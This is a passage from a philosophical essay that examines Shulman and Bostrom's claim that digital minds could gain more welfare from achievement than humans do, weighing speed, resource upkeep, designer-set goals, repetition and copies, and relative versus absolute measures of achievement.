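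It would be even worse to leave a practical problem unsolved to make it a better challenge. Suppose a digital mind could cure a disease this afternoon, but decided to spend a year doing it using only nineteenth-century chemistry. Unlike capsaicin, the restriction would give the mind something new to be good at, but patients would die in the meantime. The mind should cure the disease first and try the nineteenth-century method afterwards, when it would be just as difficult and would no longer harm anyone.

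### Goals that come from a designer

Designers who wanted a digital mind to have valuable achievements might choose its goals for it. They could estimate its abilities, find a conjecture that would take about 60% of its capacity to prove, and build the mind so that it wanted more than anything to prove that conjecture. One might doubt that such a goal is really the mind's own.

The doubt isn't justified just because somebody else set the goal. Supervisors often suggest thesis topics, and a student who spends four years on one has still achieved something when she finishes. Bostrom also allows that people can give each other purposes. If a friend very much wants you to learn a song by yourself and sing it at his wedding, you have a new reason to practise, and no machine can do the practising for you.

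The student and the singer, though, could have refused the suggestion. They weighed it against other things they cared about and accepted it. A mind that has wanted to prove one conjecture since its first moment never made such a decision. It might endorse the goal on reflection, but its designers could have built in that endorsement too. Humans are partly in the same position, since nobody chooses the desires and values they start with, and many people owe their ambitions to their parents. If a goal had to be free of all outside influence to be someone's own, no human would have goals of their own.

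A more reasonable test is whether the mind can reconsider. A woman whose parents raised her to be a violinist may come to love the violin for her own reasons, or she may decide she would rather be a doctor. If she couldn't give up the violin even when she saw no point in playing, her success would look more like a symptom of compulsion than an achievement. By this test, a designer's goal can become the mind's own if the mind can weigh it against other values and would drop it if they gave it good enough reason. Shulman and Bostrom's super-achievers, whose motivation never flags, might fail if nothing could make them stop, but they would pass if they kept going only because they still had good reason to.

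Keller's view is more permissive. Since he thinks that achieving even an irrational goal is good for a person, he has no obvious reason to exclude a goal that the mind can't give up. But designers could then easily produce welfare by giving a mind an unshakeable desire to do whatever is hard for it. Anyone who thinks this is too easy has a reason to add a condition about whose goal it is.

Designers might also be tempted to deceive. Near the end of *The Grasshopper*, Suits describes a vision in which people in his utopia decide that their lives are scarcely worth living if they are only playing games. So they persuade themselves that houses built by hand are better, and that scientific problems machines solved long ago need solving again. A designer could do the same to a digital mind by telling it that an old theorem was still unproved. The mind would find the proof by itself, and the work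 would be just as hard, so by Bradford's standard it would have achieved as much as if the designer had told the truth. But if it wanted to discover something nobody knew, it would have failed without finding out.

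## What follows for the claim that digital minds gain more from achievement

Suppose a digital mind has hard, worthwhile goals of its own and gains something each time it reaches one. Shulman and Bostrom's claim concerns how much welfare such a mind gets from the resources it uses, so we also need to know how many goals it reaches and at what cost:

achievement-value per unit of resources = (value per project × projects per subjective year × subjective years) ÷ resources used

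The objection from ease concerns only how much value each project has. Even if that value is high, a mind won't produce welfare efficiently if each project uses a great deal of resources.

### Speed and upkeep

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a human completes one demanding project a year, gains 100 units of welfare from each, and uses 100 units of resources a year. A digital mind finds its projects just as demanding and gains as much from each, but it runs 1,000 times faster. In one calendar year it lives 1,000 subjective years, completes 1,000 projects and gains 100,000 units of welfare.

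Shulman and Bostrom cite an argument by the economist Robin Hanson that doubling a mind's speed would take close to twice the hardware, up to speeds well beyond the human range. The table shows one calendar year. "Upkeep" means the resources a mind uses per subjective year.

| | Projects | Welfare | Resources | Welfare per unit of resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Fast mind, same upkeep as the human | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1 |
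| Slow mind, a tenth of the upkeep | 1 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Fast mind, a tenth of the upkeep | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10 |

Speed cancels out, and the only advantage left in the last column is that upkeep takes fewer resources. Near the limits of technology, each further increase in speed would take more resources than the last, so the fastest minds would be less efficient than slower ones.

This depends heavily on the claim that digital minds will be cheap to run. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that Shulman and Bostrom offer little argument for this claim and cite no source, apart from an implicit appeal to falling hardware prices. They do observe that virtual goods tend to cost less than houses and transport, and that digital minds wouldn't fall ill or grow old. They also imagine, as an illustration and not an estimate, that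 the energy that sustains one human for a month might sustain ten digital minds for a year, a 120-fold advantage.

Speed matters more if we ask what the *next* unit of resources would do. Suppose we have 1,000 units to give away. The human could use them to buy better tools or hire an assistant, but only the digital mind could use them to live ten extra years before next January and complete ten more projects, even if its upkeep takes no fewer resources than hers. Shulman and Bostrom make this point about years of life, and it also applies to achievement. Since decisions about sharing resources are usually about the next unit, a fast mind could have a much stronger claim than the table suggests.

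But some projects depend on processes that don't speed up when the mind does. If a medical experiment takes a month, a mind that runs 1,000 times faster than a human brain would wait about 83 subjective years for the result. Pausing or slowing down while it waited would save resources, but it would then finish medical projects hardly any faster than we do, so mathematics would suit it better.

Literary Hub's *Will Humanity Ever Fully Include the Nonhuman World in Its Moral Circle* leaves open whether brains with faster "clock speeds" experience more welfare in a given time. This matters more for pleasure than for achievement, because we can count finished proofs without knowing what it was like to find them. But it still matters for achievement if the value of each proof depends on how long the mind struggled, as it does when Bradford measures effort in eff-minutes.

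### What harder goals cost

A digital mind could also be more capable than a human without being faster. Suppose it has 1,000 times the processing power of a small digital mind and uses all of it on goals that stretch it. If achievement-value depends on the share of its capacity that a mind uses, each of the larger mind's projects is worth no more than one of the small mind's, because both minds are equally stretched, even though the larger mind's project takes 1,000 times as much computation.

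On this measure, the most efficient achiever is the smallest mind that can achieve anything. Shulman and Bostrom discuss a similar pattern, saying that if welfare grows more slowly than resource use as minds get larger, the way to get the greatest total welfare is to build vast numbers of tiny minds. Here welfare doesn't grow with size at all, so someone who wanted as much achievement as possible from a fixed supply of electricity should build minds with very little ability and give them tasks like long division. I doubt that many people who value achievement would welcome this.

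Hurka's plan tree suggests the opposite. The average value per goal rises from 2.4 units in a three-level plan to 19 in a twenty-level one, so if every goal takes the same resources to reach, the larger plan yields about eight times as much value per unit of resources. But this assumes that distant sub-goals count fully. If their contribution instead falls to a quarter of its size with each level, larger plans are barely more efficient, because the average goal is worth 1.25 units in a three-level plan and at most about 1.33 in a larger one.

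It isn't obvious that hard goals are worth paying for even when the mind stays the same size. Suppose it can spend 60% of its daily capacity on one hard proof, or on 100 easy proofs that take 0.6% each. The cost is the same. Which is better for it depends on how achievement-value rises with the share of capacity:

- If the value is proportional to the share, the 100 easy proofs are worth exactly as much as the hard one.
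- If it rises with the square of the share, the hard proof is worth 100 times as much as all the easy ones together.
- If there is a threshold somewhere between 0.6% and 60%, the easy proofs are worth nothing.

So the objection from ease affects the total value of a mind's achievements only if value rises faster than effort. Someone who thinks value is proportional to effort can agree that each easy success is worth very little and still hold that a mind that keeps busy with easy tasks does as well as one that struggles with hard ones.

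### Adding up shares over a life

Von Kriegstein uses percentage effort to measure single achievements, and it behaves oddly when we add up the percentages over a life. Imagine an agent that works at full intensity all its life and completes one project a year. The total depends heavily on when it adopts its goals and whether they have deadlines:

| How the agent holds its goals | Life of 40 years | Life of 40,000 years |
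|---|---|---|
| All open-ended, and all adopted at the start | 100% | 100% |
| Open-ended, each adopted when the last one is complete | 428% | 1,117% |
| Each adopted when the last is complete, with a one-year deadline | 4,000% | 4,000,000% |

In the first row, the available resources for every goal are those of the agent's whole life. Unless an hour can serve two goals at once, the shares can't add up to more than 100%, however long the agent lives. In the second row, the agent who lives for 40 years spends one of its 40 remaining years (2.5%) on the first project and all of its last year (100%) on the last project. Living 1,000 times longer multiplies the total by only 2.6. In the third row, every project scores 100%, so the total is proportional to the length of the life.

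The agent does the same work in every row, so it is hard to believe that adopting its goals one at a time and giving each a deadline could multiply the benefit by 40. Dividing each year's project into twelve parts with monthly deadlines would increase the benefit further, since every part would score 100%. This is a reason to doubt the first row, though an opponent of digital super-achievers might like it because it would mean that a mind with a thousand subjective lifetimes gains no more from achievement than a human does.

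Measuring effort in full-effort hours, the hours a mind works multiplied by the share of its maximum intensity it uses, avoids this problem. By that measure, the agent puts in 40 years of full effort in the shorter life and 40,000 in the longer one, whatever its deadlines. If achievement-value is proportional to effort, the longer life contains 1,000 times as much achievement-value.

### Repetition and copies

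In our totals so far, we have assumed that a mind's thousandth project is worth as much to it as its first. Von Kriegstein denies that regular success makes achievements smaller.

This is convincing about the size of each achievement, but the thousandth could be as large as the first and still add less to the mind's welfare, just as a thousandth friend might. Suppose the benefit grows with the square root of the number of projects. A mind that completes 1,000 times as many projects as a human would gain only about 32 times as much welfare. The fast mind with a tenth of the human's upkeep uses 100 times as many resources, so it would gain about a third as much welfare per unit of resources.

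An operator could avoid diminishing value by running 1,000 slow copies instead of one fast mind. Each copy would complete one project and get the full 100 units from it. Diminishing value therefore limits how much one mind can gain from achievement but does little to limit the total gain across a population.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that having many digital minds wouldn't make any one of them a super-beneficiary, and that the population needn't be efficient as a group either. A billion minds that each need and gain as much as a human would have an enormous total gain but no advantage per unit of resources. The post acknowledges that Shulman and Bostrom may just have put their discussion of reproduction in the wrong section. In the example above, the 1,000 copies are more efficient than the human because each needs few resources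 to run, not because there are many of them.

It may also be unclear how many achievers there are. Shulman and Bostrom note that an exact copy of a mind might be a new person or just another instance of the same person. If 1,000 copies go through identical steps to the same proof, we could say that one person has proved one theorem. The case for counting 1,000 achievements is stronger if the copies prove different theorems. But if the copies are still one person, and achievement has diminishing value within a life, running many copies has no advantage over running one fast mind.

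### Too much of one good

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* raises a worry about minds that maximise one good. This worry is most serious if, as some objective list theories hold, the best lives contain a balance of different goods. Boredom is one reason humans move from one good to another, and a mind that never got bored might have no reason to move on.

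The size of the problem depends on how balance among goods affects welfare. Suppose a human's life contains 10 units each of achievement, friendship and knowledge, while a digital mind has 1,000 units of achievement and one unit of each of the others. If we add the units, the digital mind scores 1,002 and the human scores 30. One simple way to reward balance is to multiply the three amounts and take the cube root. Both lives then score 10, so the digital mind's extra achievement only makes up for its having less friendship and knowledge.

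I think the objection works against a mind that cares only about its projects, but not against digital minds in general. Boredom is a crude way to produce a balanced life, and a mind that understood the value of friendship could stop work to see its friends without first getting bored. But if it divides its subjective years equally among the three goods, it completes a third as many projects, and the totals above shrink accordingly.

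### The accounts compared

The value of a single project still depends on which account of achievement is right. This table compares what each of two digital minds gains from completing one project with what a human gains from completing a project that stretches her. The coasting mind completes the same project as the human, with ease. The stretched mind completes a far harder project, which stretches it as much as the human's stretches her.

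| What the value depends on | Coasting mind | Stretched mind |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of intense effort | Nothing | The same, or more if it can make more effort |
| Share of the agent's resources | Less | The same |
| Effort the task would take other humans | The same | More, if humans could do the task at all |
| Effort the task would take other digital minds | Little or nothing | Depends on how hard its peers would find it |
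| How likely an average human would be to fail | The same | Slightly more at most |
| Skill and ingenuity by absolute standards | The same | More |
| Size of the plan | The same, if it needs the same plan | More, if its plan is larger |
| Nearness to the limit of the agent's ability | Less | The same |

The stretched mind gains so little in the fifth row because a chance of failure can't exceed 100%, and an average human would probably fail at even the first project. Dunkle's account produces either the third or the fourth row, depending on the reference class.

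On every account, the coasting mind gains no more than the human from the same project. But if it gains anything, it may gain more per unit of resources, because it can complete the project quickly and with few resources. The stretched mind does at least as well as the human in every row except perhaps the fourth. So on most of these accounts, a digital mind with suitable goals and low upkeep gains more welfare from achievement per unit of resources than a human does, even if no single achievement benefits it more than it would benefit the human.

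### Parity with less capable beings

In the second and last rows, a stretched mind gains exactly as much as a human, so the value of an achievement is relative to the achiever's ability. This appeals to anyone who doubts that proving superhuman theorems brings superhuman benefits. But by the same reasoning, an achievement shouldn't be worth less to beings who are less capable than the average adult just because their ability is lower.

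A purely relative measure has some attractive results. Von Kriegstein has an aunt with Parkinson's disease, for whom walking to the grocery store is more of an achievement than it is for him. On this measure, her walk could be as great an achievement as an athlete's hardest race, and a child who needs all her skill to build a tower of blocks could gain as much as an architect. Hirji doesn't find it intuitive that an able-bodied person who runs a half marathon achieves more than a recent amputee who runs a mile, provided they try equally hard. She therefore questions von Kriegstein's proposal to count how likely an average adult would be to fail. The amputee's disability counts in her favour because it makes the mile hard for her, but the proposal gives her no further credit because an average adult could run a mile. Hirji thinks it strange that the disability should count both for and against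 her.

A relative measure also implies that losing ability need not make someone's achievements less valuable to her, which is harder to accept. Suppose a mathematician has a stroke and can now do only simple sums, which stretch her as far as her research used to. By this measure, she gains as much from her sums as she did from her theorems, though the stroke may have harmed her in many other ways. Hirji could say that her old abilities still set the standard, as Taylor's do while she recovers from her concussion. But if the injury is permanent, those abilities seem to be gone, and it would be odd if the same sums did more good to someone who had never been able to do anything harder. If we think the stroke made the mathematician's achievements less valuable, we should expect an upgrade to make a digital mind's achievements more valuable, as long as its tasks still stretch it.

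Animals raise the same issue. A crow might need all its ingenuity to open a latched box. If the crow can achieve things at all, a relative measure implies that it could gain as much from opening the box as a physicist gains from her best theory. The philosopher Shelly Kagan would reject this. In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, an overview of his book *How to Count Animals, More or Less*, he argues that animals matter morally but have a lower moral status than people. Separately, he thinks that people's lives normally go much better than animals' lives because they contain many goods, including achievement, that animals lack or have only in lesser forms.

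Kagan's reasoning about welfare naturally extends beyond humans. If a crow gains less than a physicist because opening a box is a lesser achievement than developing a theory, then the physicist should gain less from her theory than a digital mind gains from a much deeper one. We can't use an absolute standard to place humans above crows, then switch to a relative one when digital minds could surpass us, without explaining why.

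In a 2020 report for Rethink Priorities, Jason Schukraft defines a being's capacity for welfare as how good or bad its life can go, as opposed to how it actually goes. On an objective list theory, beings can differ in which goods are available to them and in how much of each good they can attain. Octopuses, for example, may never have friendships because they are solitary. A relative measure of achievement removes differences in how much achievement beings can attain, but not differences in whether they can achieve anything at all. Someone could therefore deny that the crow gains as much as the physicist by arguing that crows can't achieve anything, perhaps because they don't form complex plans or have justified beliefs about how their actions will work.

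A threshold of this kind would be reasonable, but it has to be set at some level of ability. One low enough to include small children may also include crows, and one high enough to exclude crows may also exclude some humans with severe cognitive disabilities. A threshold that included every human and nothing else, with no further benefit for greater ability, would look suspiciously convenient. But a critical point near the human level would be less surprising on a theory that bases welfare on human nature, as Shulman and Bostrom say about the size of minds.

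Schukraft restricts the capacity for welfare to the normal range for a species, so an ordinary pig's capacity is no greater just because someone could engineer a pig to feel extreme pleasure. It is unclear what the normal range would be for digital minds that engineers can redesign frequently. Even a mind with an enormous capacity for achievement may gain very little welfare from achievement if it spends its life processing insurance claims.

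Schukraft attributes another argument for parity, based on fairness, to the philosopher Tatjana Višak. Suppose a mouse can have at most 10 units of welfare and has 9, while a human can have 100 and has only 10. If we give priority to whoever is worse off, we should help the mouse first, although it is doing nearly as well as a mouse can and the human is doing terribly. Višak concludes that theories on which humans have far more welfare than animals must be false. Kagan agrees that we shouldn't help the mouse first, but he thinks this is because the mouse has lower moral status.

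We could replace the mouse with a human who has 90 units of welfare out of a possible 100, and compare her with a digital mind that has 1,000 out of a possible 100,000. Giving priority to the worse off would now mean helping the human first, and I suspect that many people who thought it absurd to help the mouse first would find this acceptable. If so, the mouse case may be unreliable evidence that welfare is relative to capacity, because our reaction to it may just reflect partiality towards humans.

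Perhaps the most plausible view is the one von Kriegstein finds most promising, on which both relative and absolute factors determine how great an achievement is. The third-grader who swims 1,000 metres then gets full credit for coming close to her limit, and Michael Phelps gets further credit for what he can do. This view avoids parity with crows while still allowing that a relative measure captures something important. But it also restores the digital mind's advantage. A digital mind working close to its limit would match a similarly stretched human on the relative factor and could exceed her on the absolute one. It would then gain more from each achievement, as well as completing more of them.

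### If digital minds gain nothing from achievement

The objection from ease might instead succeed completely, perhaps because achievement is valuable only when it takes effort and digital minds can't exert effort. This wouldn't trouble a hedonist, since the other paths to superhuman welfare don't depend on achievement.

But she might have other reasons to doubt that digital minds could be super-beneficiaries. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* expresses scepticism that one conscious mind can feel more intense pleasure than another. Its author thinks one of the best ways to compare pleasures between minds implies that every mind's greatest pleasure is equally intense, much as everybody's maximum percentage effort is 100%. If both ideas were right, a digital mind couldn't surpass humans in the intensity of its pleasures or the size of its achievements.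 It could surpass them only by living longer or more cheaply, or by being in a good state more of the time. A commenter on the post replies that we could start with a digital copy of a human brain and change it step by step, with each step clearly making its experiences more intense. That seems possible in principle, and if it is, the maximum for pleasure isn't the same for every mind.

For an objective list theorist, the loss depends on how much achievement matters. Shulman and Bostrom mention knowledge, achievement, friendship, moral virtue and aesthetic appreciation as common items on the list. Suppose the same resources give a human 20 units of welfare from each item and a digital mind 200. The digital mind then gets ten times as much welfare in total. If its achievements turn out to be worthless to it, it still gets 800 units to the human's 100, or eight times as much.

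The loss is greater if a good life needs balance. The multiplication rule, which now uses a fifth root because there are five goods, gives the human a score of 20 and the digital mind a score of 200. If the digital mind gets only 2 units from achievement, its score falls to about 80, which is four times the human's score instead of ten. If it gets nothing from achievement, it scores zero, however much it has of the other goods. But the same rule would give zero to a woman with wide knowledge, close friends, a good character and a love of music who had never achieved anything difficult. Her life surely isn't worthless, so the rule must give balance too much weight.
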